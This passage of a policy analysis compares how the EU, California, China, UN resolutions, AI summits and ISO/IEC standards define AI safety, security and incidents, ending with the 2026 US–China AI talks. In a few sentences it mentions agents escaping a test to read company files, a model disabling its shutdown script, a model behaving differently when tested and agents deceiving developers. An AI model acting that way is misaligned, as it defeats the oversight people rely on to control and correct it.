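| | California | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services; "critical safety incident" | Whether the agent dangerously deceived its developer |
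| | China | Above the thresholds, by the victim | Provincial CAC office; "cybersecurity incident" | Whether the developer must report too |
| Banned political answer | EU | No | None | Whether the output led to a listed harm |
| | California | No | None | Little |
| | China | Yes | Competent authority; "illegal content" | Whether it is also a cybersecurity incident |
| Discriminatory hiring model | EU | Yes, under the high-risk rules | Market surveillance authority; "serious incident" | When unequal results are unlawful |
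| | California | No | None | Little |
| | China | Probably not | None | Tools that employers offer to the public |
| Stolen weights | EU | Yes, for Code signatories | AI Office; "serious incident" | Whether theft alone meets Article 3(49) |
| | California | Only after death or injury | Office of Emergency Services; "critical safety incident" | How the developer would find out |
| | China | Probably | Provincial CAC office; "cybersecurity incident" | What counts as a direct loss |

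None of the four cases clearly requires a report in all three places, but the theft case could if the thief used the stolen model to shut down a large hospital's network and patients died. In Europe, the developer would have to report within the Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure. The developer would also have to report in California, because the stolen weights had led to a death. In China, the first report would come from the hospital, which would have an hour to make it if the authorities had classed its network as critical infrastructure. Officials who exchange warnings, for instance through the US–China incident channel announced in September 2026, may therefore hold different information about the same event.

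Only China would require a report of the political answer, and only the EU would require one of the hiring model. The requirement depends on whether a government uses its AI rules to protect the political order or equal treatment, not on whether anyone meant harm.

The line between safety and security makes little difference to most of these duties. California's "safety" term covers both stolen weights and loss of control, with the same 15-day deadline. China's "cybersecurity incident" can be a hacker's attack, a faulty server or a flood in a data centre. A company that sorted its incidents by intent would still have to check who was hurt, what was damaged and where each one occurred to know whom to notify.

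## The formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" in UN and summit texts

Governments that disagree about what counts as an AI incident have still endorsed the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI systems that uses the phrase, without a vote. The United States led the work on the text, which had 123 other co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

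### From the White House to the G7

In May 2023, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima called for technical standards for "trustworthy" AI, according to Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023). Two months later, the Biden administration added "safe" and "secure" when seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave each word its own meaning. Safety meant testing products before release, including for biological, cyber and societal risks, and publishing the results. Security meant protecting models from hackers and insiders and sharing ways to prevent misuse. Trust covered bias, privacy, the protection of children, and labels for AI-generated pictures and sound.

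The meanings of "safety" and "security" overlapped even in this version. Companies had to test for misuse under "safety", but preventing misuse was also part of "security". A researcher who reported a model's "unsafe behaviors" could earn a reward under the security heading.

On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy advanced AI systems", but used "trustworthy AI" elsewhere in their statement. They probably took the longer phrase from the White House, since their draft principles closely follow the American commitments. Both texts include "insider threat safeguards" and public reports on a model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, traces the UN's phrase to Biden's executive order of October 2023, but the White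 House and G7 texts predate that order.

The G7 leaders published their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) on 30 October, the day Biden signed that order. They welcomed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which aim "to promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". The eleven principles cover much the same ground as the American commitments made about three months earlier, but the G7 did not keep the White House's separate meanings for the three words. It neither sorted the principles under the words nor defined any of them.

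### What the phrase refers to in resolution 78/265

The UN General Assembly explains the phrase in the preamble of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as resolution 78/265. The phrase "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The Assembly lists the stages of a system's life, from pre-design to decommissioning, and then describes these systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, and "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible".

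Of these nine qualities, only "reliable" is close to what an engineer would call safety, and none clearly corresponds to "secure". A translation model could have all nine even if the company that built it kept the weights on a server that any competent attacker could break into.

In the next paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly warns that "improper or malicious" design and use could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, lead to discrimination, and increase both accidents and threats from malicious actors. That paragraph does not mention loss of control or biological or chemical weapons. The Assembly encourages measures including testing before release, watermarks, incident reports, and research into AI's effects on jobs. Each state is to choose its own rules, in line with national priorities.

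Because the resolution is limited to non-military systems, it leaves out much of what defence ministries mean by security. It covers a language model that summarises hospital records, but not the same model when an army uses it to select targets. The United States was seeking support at the time for a separate declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had backed by the autumn of 2024. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in July 2026 that AI "does not respect" the line between civilian and military use, because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield.

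### The Chinese text of the resolution

Chinese is one of the UN's six official languages, and in the official Chinese text the formula is *anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai* (安全、可靠和值得信赖). "Safe" and "secure" would both normally be translated as *anquan*, so the translators used *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* (可靠), which means "reliable", for "secure".

The Chinese translation uses *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure" in the formula and again for "reliable", one of the nine qualities listed in the preamble. As a result, the Chinese preamble requires safe, reliable and trustworthy systems to be reliable. This requirement, expressed with "must", appears only in the Chinese text. The English text includes the nine qualities in its definition of the phrase, whereas the Chinese text defines the phrase only as non-military AI systems and the stages of their life cycle, then separately requires those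 systems to have the qualities.

The Chinese text uses *anquan* for "security" when the Assembly calls for "physical security" and "artificial intelligence systems security", and also for "safety" in "online safety". It uses *kekao* for "secure" only where *anquan* would otherwise have appeared twice in a row. *Kekao* is already in the Chinese version of the 11 March draft, which is marked as having an English original, and China was not among the 55 states named as sponsors on that draft. The word therefore looks like a translator's solution rather than a concession to Beijing.

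It nevertheless brought the UN's phrase very close to China's own formula, "safe, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). In Chinese, the two formulas now differ only in their third word, so a Chinese official quoting the UN text can sound much as if he were quoting the Party.

### "Controllable" in place of "trustworthy"

President Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, five months before the UN resolution. Its official English version asks governments to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". "Secure" translates *anquan* in this text but corresponds to *kekao* in the UN resolution. The English text of China's July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan lists "safety and controllability" among its guiding principles. The choice between "safety" and "security" in these English versions is weak evidence about policy, as it is in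 the English titles of TC260's Framework.

The choice between "trustworthy" and "controllable" as the third word makes more difference. The White House's 2023 explanation described trust in terms of what the public could expect, such as fair treatment and a way to recognise fake pictures. Controllability concerns the people or institutions that direct a system, and it doesn't guarantee any of those things. For example, an employer can fully control a hiring model that gives women lower scores.

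The contrast is only partial, because in the Initiative China also asks for trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a complaint that TC260 later listed among AI's inherent risks. China uses its formula alongside demands about trade and sovereignty that no American text on AI safety contains.

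### Resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact

China also used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a resolution it led, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

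| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Main subject | Use of AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Formula | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | The same |
| Qualities attached to it | Nine | Six: privacy, sustainable development and "responsible" are missing |
| Military AI | Outside the term's meaning | The resolution "does not touch" it |

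Resolution 78/311 lists the six qualities but drops the words "refers to", so it is unclear whether they define "safe, secure and trustworthy" or only accompany it. It also omits the earlier resolution's reference to privacy, which may mean little because the Assembly reaffirmed that resolution in full.

China was more interested in access to technology. In the Chinese-led resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business conditions for companies that make or sell safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This is a separate appeal, whereas the American-led resolution uses the same adjectives within a longer paragraph about companies and competition. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, showed how his government might use them when he attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI, while thanking the United States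 for its positive role. An American official could reply that limiting investment protects national security, which was part of what "secure" meant in Washington a year earlier.

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. The Compact applies the formula beyond AI, to "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence", without defining it. Its practical importance lies in its commitment to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

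### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 produced their own non-binding declarations. The wording changed from one host to the next.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | AI used "in a manner that is safe" and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" |
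| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China joined neither text | "Safe, innovative and inclusive" AI (leaders); "AI safety and security" (ministers) |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU; not the US or the UK | "Open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

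The Bletchley Declaration used "safety" to cover intentional misuse as well as unintended problems of control, and EU legislators reused that wording in recital 110 of the AI Act. A passage that 28 countries endorsed as a statement of concern can now help a European court interpret a binding law, whereas the formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" has had no comparable legal influence.

The ministers in Seoul treated "AI safety and security" as a single subject. The principles they listed for it, such as transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight, do not distinguish protection against attack from protection against error. These principles resemble the qualities listed in the UN resolution two months earlier.

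The Paris text ends a list of seven adjectives with the American formula "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the United States refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government gave a different reason for not signing, saying that the text had too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Neither government objected to the three words themselves. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the summit ended.

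A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, whose central phrase kept "secure" and "trustworthy", added "robust" and dropped "safe". China endorsed this wording too, and the change from "safe" to "secure" is barely visible in Chinese, so the new phrase does not prove that Washington got its way.

### A network without "safety" in its name

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network, which links government bodies that test AI models, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

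By then the American institute had replaced "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation", and the British institute had replaced it with "security", so a common name with either replacement would have suited only one of them. "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe the members' methods, and they could agree on those more easily than on the harm they want to prevent. The name also doesn't specify whether they measure a model's ability to make weapons, its bias against women or its speed.

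### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN, meanwhile, kept "safety" but began to use the word on its own. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the Compact required. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members, less than two years after leading the first AI resolution. In its preliminary report that summer, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

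Representatives from 170 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its agenda included human oversight of AI systems to ensure "safety and security". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists Guterres's four priorities as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. His closing list of adjectives, "safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical", did not include "secure" or "trustworthy".

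On the same day, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and compared AI to medicines and toys, which companies must test before a child gets them. He was using "safety" in the product-safety sense found in EU law and applying it to chatbots that children confide in. He also called for action against sexual deepfakes, where the harm is usually deliberate. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, asked for "safety by design", which would fit both unsafe products and deliberate misuse.

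Before the Dialogue, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The published summary does not explain what each group meant by safety. The ranking suggests that many governments signed up to the UN formula mainly for the help with technology that came with it. Both resolutions describe that help in far more detail than any danger.

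### Whether the vagueness helps

The best argument for vague wording is the difficulty of getting 193 member states to agree, which Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called "almost impossible" at a UN summit held in the same week as the Dialogue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). If the negotiators of 2024 had tried to settle whether "safe" AI must avoid forbidden political content, or whether a "secure" supply of chips rules out export controls, they would very likely have failed. This can't be proved, but the American and Chinese texts of the time give little reason to think a stricter text would have passed. Because the phrase was left open, the United States and China could support each other's resolutions within four months. The panel and the Dialogue followed, and both can work without a definition.

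The argument against the phrase is that it makes a disagreement look settled. The first resolution left the norms unclear, although Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called it "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms". Suppose a Chinese regulator orders a company to filter its chatbot's answers about politics. The regulator could call the filter a condition of *anquan*, and a European critic could call it a breach of the "full respect" for human rights in the same preamble. The resolution contains no basis for deciding between them, and it names no body that could do so.

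The US government had promoted the formula, but the Trump administration dropped "safe" from the names of American institutions and from most of its policy texts. It did not have to withdraw from any agreement to do so, because the resolution created no rules.

The criticism that the phrase hides disagreement fits the speeches better than the resolution. In the preamble, the Assembly stresses "the urgency of achieving global consensus on" safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which suggests it did not think a consensus already existed. The phrase helped bring governments together, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular system is safe. Governments that wanted binding duties turned to a smaller group, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which China does not belong. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international agreement on AI, based on human rights, democracy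 and the rule of law.

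## ISO/IEC standards as a source of common definitions

The UN texts don't define "safe" or "secure", but engineers who write product standards need definitions so that manufacturers know what to build and testers know what to measure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. Their technical committees draft the standards, and each national body has one vote. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

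ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in 2018. The American standards body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. The Chinese body and several European ones, including Germany's DIN, are members. The EU itself has no vote, although many of its member states do.

### Safety and information security

ISO and IEC define safety in Guide 51, their instructions for committees that write about safety in standards. In the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Three other definitions explain what that means:

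- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- **Risk** is a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".
- **Tolerable risk** is the level that people accept in a particular setting, judged by "the current values of society".

A lift can therefore be safe even though lifts injure a few people every year. The public tends to take "safe" to mean free of all risk, so the guide advises committees to name the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Under that advice, an institute that tests whether AI models can help build weapons would have a name that describes that work.

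The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for a family of standards on protecting information, defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the specification from which NIST took its definition of "safe", repeats this wording. An AI developer loses confidentiality if an intruder copies a model's weights, integrity if someone secretly alters them, and availability if customers cannot reach the model.

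Neither definition mentions intent, so each covers both accidents and attacks. A burst pipe or an attacker can make a server unavailable, and a lift door can crush someone because of a worn part or sabotage. ISO and IEC distinguish safety from security by what needs protection: people, property and the environment for safety, and information for security. This is close to the division in the EU's Code of Practice, but quite different from the usual English contrast between accidents and attacks.

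### What the AI vocabulary leaves out

SC 42's own terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines "robot", "general AI" and "soft computing", but not "safety" or "security". It mentions both as examples of what can make a system trustworthy, and defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, the same chatbot could be trustworthy to one stakeholder and not to another, since a Chinese regulator may expect it to refuse certain political questions that a European user expects it to answer.

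An earlier SC 42 report, TR 24028 of 2020, took its definition of "safety" from Guide 51 and defined "security" as giving people and systems the access to data that they are authorized to have. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page on which SC 42 members compared their documents, lists both as early working definitions that are now deprecated. It also lists a second ISO/IEC definition of safety, from a report on testing AI, that has almost the same wording as NIST's.

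The two definitions of safety can lead to different conclusions about the same system. If a surgical robot injures one patient in 10,000 and doctors and patients accept that rate, the robot is safe under Guide 51. A critic could say that it is unsafe under the other definition, which depends on whether a system leads to a state that endangers life or health. A government that promises to "follow ISO" on safety has therefore not said which definition it will use.

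Revisions seem unlikely to settle this soon. A catalogue entry for the British edition of Guide 51, BSI's *Safety aspects* (2014), still lists it as current. SC 42 published its dictionary four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the dictionary's first amendment adds terms for generative AI, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Voting on the draft amendment closed in November 2025, and the catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives a publication date of March 2027. ISO registered a second amendment in October 2025.

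### Functional safety

ISO and IEC give much more detail where AI controls machinery. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as the brake that stops a falling lift. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three cases. AI can be part of the protective function, as when a camera system stops a press when it detects a hand. A conventional device can guard a machine that AI controls, as when a fixed limiter caps the speed of a robot arm. Engineers can also use AI to design the protective function.

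A technical report only provides information, so ISO and IEC began a specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to BSI, SC 42 is writing it with IEC's functional-safety specialists. The part with examples also covers how security threats can affect safety. If an attacker blinds the press camera, for example, the security failure causes a safety failure. Qi and colleagues described poisoned training data in the same way.

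These documents suit the EU's "safety components" well. They are less useful for a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin, because there is no machine to stop and the harm may happen months later in someone's home.

### What "tolerable" leaves open

Guide 51 does not set a numerical level of tolerable risk. Committees are to consider society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and its cost. They should also review the level when technology improves, because a tolerable risk may become intolerable once an inexpensive remedy exists. In its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, the IEC also leaves the level open, noting that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case", and ISO/IEC (2020) put levels of trustworthiness outside the scope of TR 24028.

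Even a single agency may accept different levels of risk. Billarand (2022), in slides on tolerable risk for a radiation-protection audience, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose limits on individual risk from a carcinogen vary with the number of people exposed. If a regulator accepts one expected cancer case in any exposed group, the acceptable risk per person is 1 in 1,000 for a group of 1,000 and 1 in a million for a city of a million.

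Governments differ more widely. For example, a company might offer the public a chatbot that advises employers on which applicants to interview, and testers might ask it 1,000 questions drawn from an official list of risks. China's 2024 requirements, TC260-003, set a minimum pass rate of 90% for such a sample. According to AI Safety in China (2025), the national standard that followed also has numerical benchmarks and groups its 31 risks into five categories, one of which is discrimination.

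| Result of the test | TC260-003 | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers reject applicants because of sex or age | 94% pass: tolerable | Probably not acceptable | The company decides |
| 120 answers call for an end to the socialist system | 88% pass: not tolerable | No breach in most cases | The company decides |

In the first row, China and the EU both count discrimination as a harm and differ only on how much of it is tolerable. The Chinese pass rate covers all the risks together, so a service can pass even if every failure is of the same kind. (Chinese law against discrimination at work would still apply to the employer.) The AI Act has no fixed pass rate. The provider must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, and it would struggle to defend 60 answers that an employer could not follow without breaking the law. In the second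 row, the governments disagree about whether there is any harm.

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. The term resembles "tolerable risk" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, but Guide 51 bases what is tolerable on the values of society, whereas NIST starts with the organisation. NIST does recognise that laws can influence what the organisation tolerates.

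The Guide 51 definition is usable for lifts because a later standard supplies the number, and engineers everywhere can build to it. The guide also sets a procedure that does not depend on politics. Engineers identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, estimate each risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. They must try a safer design first, then guards, and only then warnings to the user. An AI developer could follow the same order by leaving dangerous virology papers out of the training data, then adding a filter on the output, and relying on a warning only for the remaining risk.

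American, Chinese and European engineers could follow all of those steps together and still disagree about whether to release the model. "Tolerable" works as a common definition where societies already want roughly the same thing. Engineers rarely disagree about lifts, because lifts have long accident records and everyone wants to prevent the same injuries. The most capable AI models have short records, and the three societies have no shared aim for political content.

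The guide is also vague about who represents society. In practice, a standards committee assesses the known hazards of a particular product, or the manufacturer assesses the hazards it finds itself, and neither has to consult the people who might be hurt.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, gives a second definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. SC 42 chose this definition for its AI dictionary, 22989, which therefore defines risk differently from Guide 51. Guide 51's definition of safety depends on its definition of risk.

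The difference matters to a company that sells hiring software. Under ISO 31000, its risks include the chance that sales exceed the forecast. The chance that the software unfairly rejects women counts as a risk only to the extent that it affects the company's objectives, which may include treating people fairly or just avoiding fines. Under Guide 51, only possible harm counts as risk, and the estimate starts with the person harmed.

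Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act follows Guide 51 almost word for word in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm. But EU legislators did not copy the guide's definition of harm, which is limited to health, property and the environment. This allowed them to extend a product-safety formula to fundamental rights.

This helps to explain why the European Commission did not rely on SC 42's work alone. In May 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write their own AI standards on subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Unlike an ordinary ISO standard, a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity with the Act, so it has to address the harms in the Act, which international standards centred on an organisation's objectives may not do.

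ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a company to assess how its AI affects individuals and society, but lets the company set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. An auditor can certify that the company has a working system for managing risk, but the certificate does not show that any particular product is safe. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard for the EU AI Act.

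The Commission's request did not reject ISO. CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023, according to BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), and JTC 21 is working with SC 42 on its first amendment. A European company can therefore find "risk" defined differently in the European standard and in the AI Act, which prevails where the two conflict.

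### Adoption in the United States and China

NIST takes its definitions of "safe" and "reliability" from the ISO/IEC specification TS 5723, and its definition of "validation" from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management. It adapts its account of risk tolerance from another ISO vocabulary, Guide 73. It has also published tables that match parts of its framework to clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 and in ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk. The table for 42001 pairs "the organization's risk tolerance" with the clauses on assessing and treating AI risk. They match well because both texts let the company decide how much risk to accept.

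China's AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867, appeared a few months after ISO/IEC 22989. It is a separate national standard, but its definition of an AI system closely follows the international one: an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set. Chinese and foreign engineers can therefore agree fairly easily on what an AI system is, but the shared definition does not establish when such a system is *anquan* (safe or secure).

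The division of standards work among committees makes agreement on *anquan* harder. China's national committee for information technology is responsible for GB/T 41867 and follows SC 42, but AI *anquan* standards belong to TC260, the cybersecurity committee. TC260 set up a working group for them in spring 2026, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group, whose 89 members include the Chinese branches of Microsoft and Siemens. A new study group will compare Chinese cybersecurity standards with international ones and help China propose its own standards abroad. At ISO and IEC, the specialists who joined SC 42 to write TS 22440 came from functional safety. Delegates from the two sides could therefore both be experts on "AI safety standards" but have spent their careers on different problems.

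Even a shared vocabulary may not be precise enough for a rule. TC260's working group is preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents, and SESEC reports complaints that the definition of an "intelligent agent" is unclear. The definition of an AI agent in ISO/IEC 22989 would do little to resolve them. It covers automated entities that sense and respond to their environment and act to achieve their goals, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner. The Chinese proposal is narrower and covers applications that can use a device's tools to carry out a user's wishes.

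### Misuse, loss of control and content

The ISO/IEC definitions cover some of the cases that divide governments and miss others.

| Case | Safety (Guide 51) | Information security (ISO/IEC 27000) |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster obtains a fake bank letter | Probably, if the misuse was predictable | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Only through later harm | Yes |
| An agent breaks out of a test and reads a company's files | Only if it causes damage | Yes, for the company |
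| A hiring model discriminates | No | No |
| A chatbot gives a banned political answer | No | No |

Guide 51 includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition was evidently written with ordinary consumers in mind, since the guide's examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities. But it depends on whether the behaviour is predictable, and any developer can now predict that fraudsters will use a chatbot. A rare, highly skilled attack fits the definition less easily because it may be unforeseeable in the guide's sense, even though its consequences would be much worse.

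The term in ISO/IEC 22989 closest to "loss of control" is "controllability", the property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in a system's functioning. The agent doesn't have to be human, so a model that only another AI system could stop would still count as controllable. The definition is therefore weaker than Xi's demand that AI remain under human control.

SC 42 also has a specification on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), or TS 8200. It covers how to observe a system's state, how to transfer control and the cost of the transfer, all of which matter when, for instance, a self-driving car has to hand over to its driver. The project proposal, published by BSI, warns of bad consequences if an AI system "is permitted" to act wrongly without outside control. This wording describes people failing to provide a means of intervention, rather than a model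 disabling its shutdown script, as in version 3.0 of TC260's Framework. An engineer could still use the specification to test whether a handover works, provided the model does not behave differently during the test.

Neither definition covers banned political content, because an answer containing it injures nobody's health, damages no property and leaves the provider's data intact. Discrimination is also outside both definitions. SC 42 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of people, groups or objects, but does not say when the difference is wrong. China could bring banned content under Guide 51 by adding damage to the political order to the list of harms, much as EU legislators did with fundamental rights. The governments' definitions of safety would then have the same structure but different lists of harms.

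## Terms agreed and disputed in the US–China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed AI each time, but their governments described the results separately, sometimes in different words.

### May: a dialogue in one list of results

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American list of results from Beijing, covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The following week, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

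Guo was confirming what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, had already told CNBC. But Bessent spoke of a "protocol" with a narrower purpose, above all "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Focusing on non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals is convenient for two rivals because neither has to discuss its own conduct. Guo named no source of harm and said only that AI should serve human civilisation and the well-being of the international community.

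### September: matching sentences without "safety"

The dialogue began as part of the trade talks led by two economic officials, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry said the two men set it up during consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held a first session there, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither CAISI nor TC260 leads the dialogue, which may be one reason its published terms are so general.

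After the Washington summit, each government issued a list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's eight-point list, as quoted by HK01.

| Point | White House | Xinhua (in translation) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
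| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | In November this year |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name of the technology, the sentences are almost identical. The American ones contain neither "safety" nor "security", and the Chinese ones do not contain *anquan*, the words that cause most of the trouble elsewhere. Journalists introduced the word "safety", as in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). "Risk" and "incident" are easier to translate, but each government can still decide for itself what is at risk.

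The lists record political promises. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would call it "Super Intelligence", according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* (2026). He has also complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) reports that, after the summit, the White House said the United States and China had agreed to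 adopt the new term "for applicable technologies". Three days later, Trump ordered his own agencies to use it.

Xinhua's list uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. When a journalist asked about the difference, the Foreign Ministry said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects their choice of the term", as translated in Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese text, on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, the ministry says it respects the American *tifa* (提法), or way of putting something. The ministry does not adopt the American term, and it invites all parties to "seek consensus", which suggests that the leaders had not settled the wording. Two days later Guo still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US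 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Trump himself described less agreement than the fact sheet did, writing on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Mint notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied it. Most likely, Xi made a polite remark or raised no objection, and the White House counted this as agreement.

The name could matter if it changed what the talks cover. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, the dialogue would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July or most other AI now in use.

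Washington does not seem to intend this. Trump's order defines "super intelligence" to cover the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, explains the term as what people commonly call AI. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent has suggested discussing autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Officials in both countries already associate these dangers with current or near-future models.

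For now, the name probably doesn't change the scope, but it could later, because "applicable technologies" has no published definition and the order asks for a new statutory one. If Congress chose a narrower definition, China might treat a faulty medical chatbot as an "AI incident" while the US did not treat it as an "SI incident".

### Human control, broad and narrow

The US and Chinese governments use similar words for only one substantive idea, that people should stay in control of AI. The idea goes back to November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

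According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should jointly guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's account on CNBC, in which he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

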